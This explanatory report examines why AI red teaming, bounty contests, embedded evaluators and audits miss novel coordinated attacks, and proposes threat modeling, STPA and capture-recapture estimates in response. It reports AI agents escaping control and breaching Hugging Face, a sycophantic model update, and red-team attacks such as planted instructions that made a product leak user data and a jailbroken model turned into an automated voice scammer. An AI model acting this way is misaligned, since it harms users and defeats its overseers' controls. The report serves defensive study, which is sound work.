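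California's claim is about what OpenAI should have expected, and it doesn't require anyone to have predicted a message board or 700 cooperating agents. Miller and colleagues made a similar argument about Tay. If California is right, the attack could have been foreseeable even if it was new to the people who reviewed the tests.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing.

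OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may help OpenAI answer the charge that it was unusually careless, but it helps less on whether the problem was foreseeable, at least if the other labs had identified it before July. The case is at an early stage, and California has not yet proved its allegations.

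## What are red teams rewarded for finding?

Most red teams are paid for finding new ways to cause harms that someone has already listed. A tester who finds an unlisted harm, or an attack that requires 500 accounts, often gets credit only if the developer chooses to give it.

### Contracts, scores, bounties and deadlines

Suppose the city hires a red team to test its chatbot for two weeks. The contract lists three categories: hate speech, weapons advice and personal data. On the second day, a tester notices the repair queue.

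False streetlight reports are out of scope under this contract. She can mention them in her report, and a sensible client will be grateful, but she will have spent a day on work the city didn't order and won't pay extra for.

The city may also want a success rate, so that it can compare this year's bot with next year's. A rate needs a fixed set of tests. If 20 of 1,000 test prompts get a harmful answer, the rate is 2%. If the tester adds the landlord's attack and the bot fails it, the rate rises only to 2.1% (21 of 1,001), because a flaw that could keep the repair crew on the wrong street all year counts the same as one rude answer. Adding the test also makes the two bots' rates no longer comparable, unless somebody runs it on the old bot too.

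A bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who break stated rules. A bounty for harmful answers would pay nothing for the landlord's sixty reports, because they contain nothing the bot should refuse. A bounty for getting around account limits might pay for his opening sixty accounts, but his forty real tenants break neither rule.

A launch date discourages testers from looking for unlisted flaws, even though it excludes no attack in principle. Suppose a tester finds two flaws a day in the listed categories, but has only a one-in-ten chance of finding one in a day spent looking outside them. At $500 a flaw, she earns $1,000 a day from the list and an average of $50 from exploring. An unlisted flaw would have to pay $10,000 for exploring to earn her as much. With a flat fee she would earn the same either way, but with two weeks to go she still won't want to hand in an empty report.

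| Arrangement | Is a novel coordinated attack in scope? | Does it count? | Does anyone pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with named categories | Only if it leads to a named harm | As a remark in the report | The fee is the same either way |
| Success rate on fixed tests | No, because nobody has written the test | Barely, even after somebody adds it | No |
| Bounty for breaking rules | Only if one of its steps breaks a rule | If the developer can reproduce it | Perhaps, for that step |
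| Open testing until launch | Yes | If the team has time to demonstrate it | Nothing extra |

Developers could correct for this in their safety frameworks, but none of the twelve that SaferAI assessed scored above 10% on finding unknown risks.

### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft's in-house red team has more freedom than the city's. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations since 2021. Its first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people use it.

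The team starts from the damage that could follow in the real world and works backward to the paths an adversary could take. In its experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques. The team then narrows the search by considering what the system can do. For example, if a small model can't read text encoded in base64, attacking it with base64 instructions isn't worthwhile. New abilities can also make new attacks possible. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak, or prompt into bypassing their safeguards.

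Where people use the system matters because the same model might help a novelist in one product and summarize patient records in another. A tester who asked where people use the city's bot would get to the repair queue quickly, without having to think of a landlord first.

The team also attacks whole products. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the product write a script to run those functions, and the script extracted private user data. Testing the model alone would probably have missed this attack, because it depended on the software around the model.

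Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks are no substitute for red teaming because they measure "preexisting notions of harm". When models became more persuasive, for example, the team wanted to know whether a scammer could use one. It jailbroke a model, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Findings like this can become the basis of a new benchmark, so open-ended work can add to the list of harms that others test for.

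In Microsoft's template for describing an attack, the actor can be several people and can include harmless users who run into a failure by accident. But the actors in the five published case studies each act alone: two are adversarial users, and the others are a scammer, a person in distress and an average user. The case studies illustrate a much larger body of work, so the team may have tested groups elsewhere.

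The red team only identifies risks, and product teams fix them. Red team members therefore have one less reason to keep quiet about an awkward discovery, because they won't have to fix the problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers risks from AI agents, leaks of the company's information, and "account and platform integrity". The last category comes closest to covering coordinated attacks. It includes bypassing automation controls, manipulating the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evading bans, all of which would help one person run sixty accounts.

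Some of the other terms fit such attacks less well. Prompt injection against someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works once in ten tries doesn't qualify, even though a crowd could easily try often enough for it to succeed. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The landlord's attack might not meet either condition, since the people at the dark crossing may never have used the bot, and no single patch would stop forty real tenants.

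Jailbreaks are out of scope for the public program, but OpenAI runs private contests for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. Five people who each used a different prompt to get a different question answered wouldn't have qualified for the main prize, though OpenAI could have given them smaller awards at its discretion.

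Anthropic's contests have been similar. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in which participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers another with eight levels, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announces a third for an updated version of Anthropic's weapons filter. All three date from the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet period, so Anthropic may have changed its terms since.

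| Program | What wins | Top prize | Would a novel coordinated attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Abuse in listed categories, and some other flaws case by case | Varies | Some of its steps might |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology | One prompt that unlocks five set questions | $25,000 | No |
| Anthropic, ten questions | Detailed answers to all ten | $15,000 | No |
| Anthropic, eight levels | Passing all eight, with one jailbreak or several | $20,000 for one, $10,000 for several | Only as a way to pass the levels |
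| Anthropic, updated filter | A jailbreak that works across many weapons topics | $25,000 | Only if it gets past the filter |

The eight-level challenge suited groups best because it offered a prize for passing each level with a different jailbreak. Four teams shared $55,000, and two of them won this way. But the teams were cooperating to beat a filter that evaluated one conversation, which is different from an attack that works only because many people take part.

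Bounty hunters also have little reason to look for flaws outside the rules. In the ten-question contest, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying for a prize of up to $15,000. Even if one of them had won the full amount, the group would have averaged at most $5 an hour. People who enter on those terms presumably enjoy the puzzle or want the reputation, and a flaw outside the rules brings them neither money nor a place among the winners.

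These contests suit their purpose. A jailbreak that works on every question about weapons is much more useful to a terrorist than one that works on a single question. A fixed target also lets a developer see whether its filter is improving.

### Who chooses the testers

Developers usually choose their own outside testers and decide what to show them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves anything they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still have a weaker incentive to do so.

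OpenAI calls its independent evaluations open-ended because outside teams apply their own methods. Each evaluation still concerns a particular capability, so a team is freer to look for new routes to a known harm than for new harms. Teams also have little time. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, and listed misuse, persuasion and widespread use in society among the risks it had not assessed.

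Requiring approval seems to have changed little in the published reports. At OpenAI's request, METR (2025) removed one reference to an unpublished draft from a review of OpenAI's methods, but left its conclusions unchanged. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the post. The edits can't show whether testers wrote more cautiously because they knew who would read the draft.

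After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations with different assignments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months on whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
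- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six unpaid weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
- Goodfire studies the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed. The terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes let METR set its own priorities within that run.

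METR's assignment is the most open-ended of the four, and METR could well find another group of cooperating agents. All four assignments concern how models behave, so they don't cover a crowd of human users.

The evaluators can publish a good deal, with limits. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material. But Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

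Critics doubt that this amounts to an employee's access, and Transluce agrees that its own access doesn't. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Her point about Slack is a good one, since staff reportedly used a Slack channel to discuss their unease before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

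Independence from the developer may not be enough, either. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic AI. Whether or not those attacks are fair, evaluators who move in the same circles could overlook the same things.

### Testers without an invitation

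Researchers with no contract have a more basic problem, because testing the landlord's attack realistically would mean opening sixty accounts. A developer's rules may forbid this and its software may detect it, so a researcher could lose her access or receive a letter from a lawyer.

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people for good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI, with legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection from account suspensions. The technical protection matters most for testing coordinated attacks. It is also harder to provide, because a researcher's sixty accounts look much like those of a landlord running a real attack. Registering the experiment in advance would help, but it would also warn the developer about the test.

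*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. A broad scope would let people report unlisted attacks. A shared system could also help with attacks that combine several companies' models, which no single company's bounty is well placed to handle.

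### The cost of raising an alarm

Even a tester with good access may hesitate to name a new risk if doing so means meetings, specialists and a missed launch. Asare and Wright suggested that auditors might similarly rate the risk of fraud lower to avoid the cost of consulting an expert.

Gold, Knechel and Wallage (2010), in *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment*, found the opposite bias. They gave 208 Dutch audit managers and partners a description of a suspicious item, discovered late in an audit, that could have been either an error or fraud. Some read that they had to consult an expert and follow the advice, while others read that consulting was optional and the advice was not binding.

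Auditors under the strict rule were more willing to consult, as its designers would hope. They also rated the risk of fraud higher, although the rule did not affect whether the client was dishonest. The researchers' analysis suggests that the auditors raised their ratings to justify consulting. A similar bias at an AI developer would cause more false alarms and some wasted work, which may be acceptable if the developer also hears about more risks.

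When deadlines were tight, managers rated the risk of fraud higher, but partners and those close to becoming partners rated it lower. This is consistent with Asare and Wright's suggestion, at least for senior people, but doesn't establish why the partners rated the risk lower. If AI companies are similar, a tester's warning could become milder as it moves up to the people responsible for the launch date.

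The experiment also differs from an AI review because the auditors were given the suspicious item and only had to judge it, while a reviewer has to notice an unlisted risk and persuade colleagues that it exists. The auditors had a professional standard that directed them to consult, whereas a tester worried about streetlights may have no such rule and no obvious expert to call. So burdensome escalation could still discourage reviewers from naming new risks, though the auditing evidence suggests that a firm duty to escalate would make them more forthcoming.

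### The White House Accord's auditors

Six companies promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company sets up controls that monitor its models, an internal team checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of the board receives all the reports.

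The controls are supposed to cover risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The last requirement would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion. As far as is known, though, the auditors' job is to check the controls a company has, and the published terms don't include looking for threats those controls omit. If a company has no control for large groups of users, its auditor may have nothing to test in that area.

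The White House's later wording is broader. According to a December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". They agreed to do this by December 31 but have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. A good auditor might use that month to point out what the standards lack. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

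Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by a professional auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors because those who do the work properly will otherwise lose business to those who don't. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the argument is sound. If two audit firms both satisfy the accord, but one charges for three extra weeks of looking for unlisted attacks, a company that only needs to have an auditor will probably choose the other.

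### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Developers have legitimate reasons for narrow scopes, including comparability. As Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, a benchmark makes it easy to compare many models on the same data, which open-ended red teaming can't do. Two skilled teams with different ideas will produce different findings, so a developer can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the model or the team. Developers should therefore keep a fixed set of tests, but they don't need to spend the whole budget on them.

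Secrecy is another. OpenAI uses nondisclosure agreements so that it can show testers unreleased models and confidential documents. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Few people would want the winning prompt from a bioweapons contest published immediately. The case for secrecy is weaker for an attack like the landlord's, which requires no dangerous knowledge, although publishing it before the city had changed its queue would still invite imitators.

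Cost and a lack of expertise can also limit testing. To find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused, OpenAI retrained it for the worst case. OpenAI decided against asking outsiders to repeat the work, because few organizations have the necessary equipment and expertise. It asked them to review its methods instead, and changed the final process after hearing their recommendations. A realistic test of a coordinated attack can also be expensive if it needs hundreds of agents and a simulated city, but some tests are cheap. At the invented prices used earlier, a red team could buy 500 accounts and use their ratings to retrain the city's bot for $1,300.

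## How can one review use both approaches?

A developer can use a threat list for checks it needs to repeat, use adversary modeling to look for new threats, and add any it finds to the list. Adversary modeling tends to miss failures that involve no attacker, so the review also needs an analysis of the whole system.

### What each approach does better

A fixed list suits any test that must be repeated in the same way, such as a comparison between two vendors' chatbots. The city can also use one to set a minimum standard for every bot. A regulator can check whether a developer ran the listed tests and how the model did, but it is much harder to check a claim that the team thought carefully about attackers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that lists of AI risks can reduce blind spots and give people a shared picture of the dangers.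 But such lists take a long time to compile, and they can look more complete than they are.

Adversary modeling is better for working out attack routes, combinations of weaknesses, and priorities. A team that knows what the landlord wants and what he can afford can decide which of fifty weaknesses to fix first. But the results depend on the team's imagination, and it takes skilled people's time. It would also have been little help with the GPT-4o update, or with most of the incidents in Hoffmann's sample, because nobody was attacking.

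In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) attributes this last gap to the purpose of threat modeling. The method comes from security, which protects a system from the people around it, while safety engineering protects people from the system. Khlaaf therefore recommends safety methods for harms that an AI model causes. She also criticizes lists of possible harms because they don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it is, or how to look for it.

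### Long lists for software, short ones for people

In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Adam Shostack complains that exhaustive catalogues such as ATLAS don't help engineers who have a deadline. He thinks they have too much information and can't learn from a general list of weaknesses how their own system will fail. His colleague Dandy writes that the last thing they need is "a longer checklist or more homework".

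Shostack's alternative in *PHANTOM-B* (2026) is also a list, but it has only eight entries, and he expects a team to get through it in under an hour. He wants engineers to use the entries as prompts rather than categories. For "over-reliance", they would ask which decisions the city leaves to its chatbot, without worrying about which heading an answer belongs under. That entry and several others, such as "biases", apply even when there is no attacker. None of the eight is about large numbers of users, although a catch-all entry for missing security engineering might lead a team to consider that issue.

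His complaint is about lists that people have to read. Scandariato's students seemed overwhelmed by their catalogue, though Labunets's air traffic experts did better with one. Software can work through a list of any length, so a developer can let its automated tests grow into the thousands while limiting the prompts its staff read to one page.

### The hybrid method

The automated tests can start on the first day. Meanwhile, people can use a five-step method that the Software Engineering Institute built from three others. Mead and her colleagues expected it to combine the breadth of the Security Cards with the consistency of personas.

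1. Describe the system. The team agrees on definitions, identifies the system's purpose, its assets and its security goals, and gathers all the documents it can.
2. Brainstorm with the Security Cards. The participants include users or buyers, engineers and security experts. They record what an attack could damage, who might attack and why, and how. For each route, they check that one of their personas could use it, or add a persona who could. Nobody rejects an idea at this point, however unlikely it seems.
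3. Prune. The team drops personas who are improbable or have no realistic way to attack, and writes out the misuse cases for the rest.
4. Write a standard record of each threat.
5. Assess the risks with a formal method.

The record for the landlord might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A landlord with forty tenants |
| Purpose | More frequent repairs on his street |
| Target | The repair queue |
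| Action | He persuades each tenant to report a working streetlight |
| Result | The crew goes to his street, and a crossing elsewhere stays dark |
| Impact | Medium |
| Threat type (from STRIDE) | Tampering, at a stretch |

The choice of participants matters a lot because a security expert may never have thought about streetlights, while a clerk who has handled complaints for ten years can probably identify the landlord.

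Teams are most likely to lose novel attacks during pruning, because a tired team may dismiss an idea such as forty cooperating tenants as far-fetched. Mead recommends trying the method on a system whose threats are already known, to see whether any of the ideas that teams drop are real. She also suggests counting how many threats each group of participants contributes. The city could also keep the rejected personas, since a cheaper or more capable model might make them realistic.

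A developer can rely less on one team's imagination by asking several teams. In a related study, 108 students in teams of three or four wrote personas for attacks on a drone system, and the researchers then merged overlapping threats into new personas. Merging could also combine several lone attackers with the same target into a group.

The hybrid method has had little testing. By 2018, the institute had applied it successfully to one small example and was trying it on a medium-sized system.

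### Failures without an attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding dangerous interactions between the parts of a system, including its staff. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can cause harm even when every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers explain how they use STPA. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Then they consider four ways each controller's action could be unsafe. In the city's system, one such action is sending the repair crew to a street.

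| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The crew never visits a street whose residents don't use the chatbot |
| It is wrong or inadequate | The crew goes to a street where every light works |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The crew fixes a quiet lane before a dark crossing |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The crew keeps returning because the software still counts old reports |

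Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. If they ask how the crew could end up on a street where every light works, they will soon notice that the number of reports matters and that nobody checks them. They can find the landlord's route this way even if they never imagined a landlord. The same weakness would let his forty tenants, the AI agent with sixty accounts, or a bug that files every report twice send the crew there.

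Google's own example is a major outage in 2021. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and lowered the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a figure that was too low for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it didn't notify anyone, and the lower quota caused the outage when it took effect. The engineers had concentrated on getting the calculation right and had understood the feedback less well.

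The GPT-4o update failed in a similar way, because users' ratings were a poor guide to what was good for them. If an analyst had asked when it would be unsafe to train a model toward answers that users like, they would probably have thought of flattery.

Google reports that an STPA analysis takes weeks of engineers' work and has revealed hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems. That is a lot of work for a bin-collection bot, but it is reasonable for a leading AI model.

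Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI developer whose staff use AI agents to write code. They worked from public documents and, using one of the methods, identified about fifty questions about whether the published controls were complete or consistent. For example, the documents identified someone who could expand a system's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with a fast-acting agent. Testing the model alone would not reveal either issue.

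A developer may well have assigned these powers internally without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, so STPA depends on judgment too. A model developer can still use STPA on its own training, monitoring and release process, even if it can't use it on its customers' systems.

### Open-ended red teaming

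A red team can then test the threats from these two analyses, but some of its members should search without any list. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a trade-off between giving testers specific instructions and leaving the task open. In every case it examined, red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It also recommends that testers report any significant risks they knowingly left unexamined. Such a report would take a paragraph and help the person who decides on the release.

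Open searches are hard to repeat. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether red teaming is reliable, and that its results depend on the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A team should at least record both.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measures for automated searches that human teams could also use. They include the number of confirmed flaws per unit of time, how often a flaw reappears when testers try again, and how much an attack differs from known ones. The last measure, like the diversity score in the PersonaTeaming experiments, would undervalue the landlord's ordinary reports.

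### Turning findings into list entries

Developers could keep these discoveries from getting lost by requiring that every confirmed finding be added to the threat list before the release decision, even if they don't plan to fix it. None of the twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI assessed contained a rule like this.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, describes a comparable practice in the petroleum industry. The industry calls a risk "unknown" if the organization did not expect it, even if one employee knew about it. The risk becomes "known" when the company documents it, along with either a plan to reduce it or management's explicit acceptance. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI, where some staff had seen the agents' message board but the leaders handling the July crash had not heard about it.

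A useful entry would contain four things:

- A description broad enough to cover variants. "A small group controls a count that the city acts on" covers the landlord, his tenants and the crowd with the rating buttons. "A landlord files false reports" covers one man.
- A test at the scale of the attack, such as 500 simulated accounts.
- A record of how the team found the threat and what it assumed. Ziosi and colleagues recommend keeping this information in a risk register, with a history of changes.
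- A decision to fix the problem or accept it, with the name of the person responsible.

The developer can number the versions of its list so that results remain comparable after new entries are added. Next year's chatbot would then get one score on this year's list and another on the expanded one. Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers also accept confirmed findings from outsiders and credit them, which would give testers a reason to report flaws that no bounty covers.

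Some entries will still be open on release day. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) recommends that, before deciding on a release, a company calculate the share of known flaws it has fixed. If reviewers have found 40 flaws and engineers have fixed 34, the share is 85%, and the company knows it is shipping six unfixed flaws. But the percentage is a poor target. If the red team finds ten more flaws and the engineers fix five, the share drops to 78% even though the product is safer. A manager with an 80% target would have a reason to stop the search early.

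### Mapping the gaps in benchmarks

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 safety benchmarks in their review by whether people are aware of a risk and how well they understand it. The categories come from a scheme named after Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defense secretary.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example for the city's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that people already test for | 170 | Hate speech |
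| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 | New wordings that get past the bot's refusals |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety testers overlook | 5 | Crowds that skew online polls |
| Unknown unknowns | Risks that nobody has foreseen | 2 | None, by definition |

They propose that benchmark makers use this map to document their blind spots, which only 72 of the 210 had done explicitly. They also call for more open-ended searches and for testers to treat some familiar machine-learning problems as safety risks. For example, researchers have long known that models do worse on data unlike their training data, but few safety benchmarks test for this.

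The map counts benchmarks rather than risks, so it can't show how large each gap is. For a release review, the unknown knowns are probably the easiest gap to close, because somebody already has the knowledge. Many coordinated attacks fall into this category. Fraud investigators and forum moderators have dealt with crowds and fake accounts for years, and a reviewer could learn a lot from them in an afternoon.

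### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, can roughly estimate how many threats a review has missed. Suppose two teams review the city's chatbot separately. One finds 30 threats, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different threats, which leaves an estimated 18 that neither team found.

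*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) gives a version that works better for small samples. It adds one to each of the three numbers, does the same calculation, and subtracts one from the result, which here gives about 59.

The estimate is too low when the teams share a list. Suppose a system has 54 threats. Both teams use a list that contains 18 of them, and both find all 18. Of the 36 threats outside the list, one team finds 12 and the other finds 6, with 2 in common. The teams report 30 and 24 threats as before, but now they have 20 in common, so the formula gives 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36. They have found 34 different threats, which suggests that only 2 are left, but there are actually 20. The estimate falls as the overlap grows, and 18 of the 20 threats in common came from the shared list.

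One remedy is to group the threats by how easy they are to find and make a separate estimate for each group. Geer takes this suggestion from earlier research on software design. For the threats outside the list, this gives 12 × 6 ÷ 2 = 36, which is correct. But with such small numbers, one threat can change the estimate considerably. If the teams had 1 unlisted threat in common instead of 2, the estimate would be 72, and with 3 it would be 24.

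Teams that deliberately use different methods can cause the opposite error, because their findings will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. Geer suggests at least three independent attempts to break into the same system. The city could approximate this with three small teams that have similar skills, no shared list and no contact until all have reported.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another method, in which a developer plants flaws and counts how many the testers find. If the city planted five flaws that a single user could exploit and five that required a crowd, and the testers found four of the first kind and one of the second, it would know that its review was weaker at finding flaws that require a crowd. The planted flaws would have to be about as hard to find as real ones. Both methods are less useful when developers change the system quickly, because new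 code can bring new flaws.

A more basic objection is that there may be no total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws in modern software is practically unlimited. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which proves that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given nontrivial behavior. Geer points out that this matters for budgets, because removing one flaw is real progress if there are six but makes no noticeable difference if there are 6,000.

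If Spring is right, the 60 in the first example better describes the number of threats that teams like these could find. That number would still help a developer decide whether to pay for another week of searching. Spring's analysis also excludes design flaws, such as the city's decision to rank streets by unchecked reports. He recommends investing in fast repairs and resilient systems, because the search will never be finished.

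### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a few users, watches what happens, and then adds more users. This can catch rare failures that a short test would miss. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, while a first stage of 50,000 conversations has a 99% chance.

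Staging is less useful against coordinated attacks. A trial with 200 residents can't include a crowd of 500, and a patient attacker can wait for the full release. The city should therefore limit what the chatbot can affect as well as who can use it. For the first few months, the bot could collect streetlight reports while a person decided where to send the crew, and it could collect ratings without learning from them. Staff could then notice skewed numbers before the skew caused damage.

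Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as a street with ten times its usual number of reports, or the mayor's phone number in half the bot's answers. But a warning helps only if somebody receives it and acts on it in time. Nobody received the warning before Google's outage, and OpenAI didn't act on its warning in time to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

Monitoring also helps a developer evaluate its own review. *After Cheap Discovery* describes the "escape rate", the share of flaws that people first discover after release. The developer could calculate it separately for each kind of attack. If the review missed 3 of 30 known single-user flaws but 4 of 5 that involve coordinated users, the rates would be 10% and 80%, and the reviewers should probably spend more time on coordinated attacks. Neither rate would include attacks that nobody has noticed.

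As Zhang explains, the developer of a closed model can update filters, cut off users or shut the system down in response to what it learns. A developer that releases a model's weights loses these options, so it cannot later deal with a threat that its review missed.

One partial substitute is to offer the model as an online service for a few months before publishing the weights. That would show how people misuse the hosted version, but not what they would do after retraining it. Organizations that use an open-weight model can still monitor their own systems. If the city's chatbot ran on an open-weight model, the staff could watch the repair queue as before, but nobody could monitor a copy on a criminal's computer.

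### Can tests show that a system is safe?

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes him, adds that Anthropic admitted that month that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Collman and colleagues likewise argue that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone with more time or a better method may get more out of it.

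The objection applies to a combined review too, since adversary models and red teams can also find problems but can't show that none remain. Tests can still support limited claims about safety. If the chatbot gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions from residents, the city can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such questions is below 0.1%. This estimate doesn't apply to attackers, because they won't choose their questions at random.

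Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as the minimum risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a structure to bear more than its expected load. If a model fails 0.2% of the time in tests, a developer with a tenfold margin would plan for 2%. This is sensible for risks that the tests cover imperfectly, but it doesn't work for a risk that nobody found, because the measured rate is zero and multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero.

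Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate that missing part directly. They ask for the probability that a developer failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability, or could not control it, and for the total remaining risk. They expect critics to dispute the figures, and want them published partly so that people can correct them. Capture-recapture and planted flaws could provide some of the evidence, but neither can measure the chance of a catastrophe unlike anything the teams have considered. Collman and colleagues also believe that an honest estimate would show current AI development to be unacceptably risky, a conclusion many developers would reject.

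Khlaaf would narrow the claim instead. Makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car should work, and assess its safety in those conditions. She proposes doing the same for AI, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all. The city could specify that its chatbot handles only bins, permits and streetlights, that it never changes the crew's route without a supervisor, and that staff review its ratings before it learns from them. Reviewers could then test whether those limits hold, including against 500 people at once.
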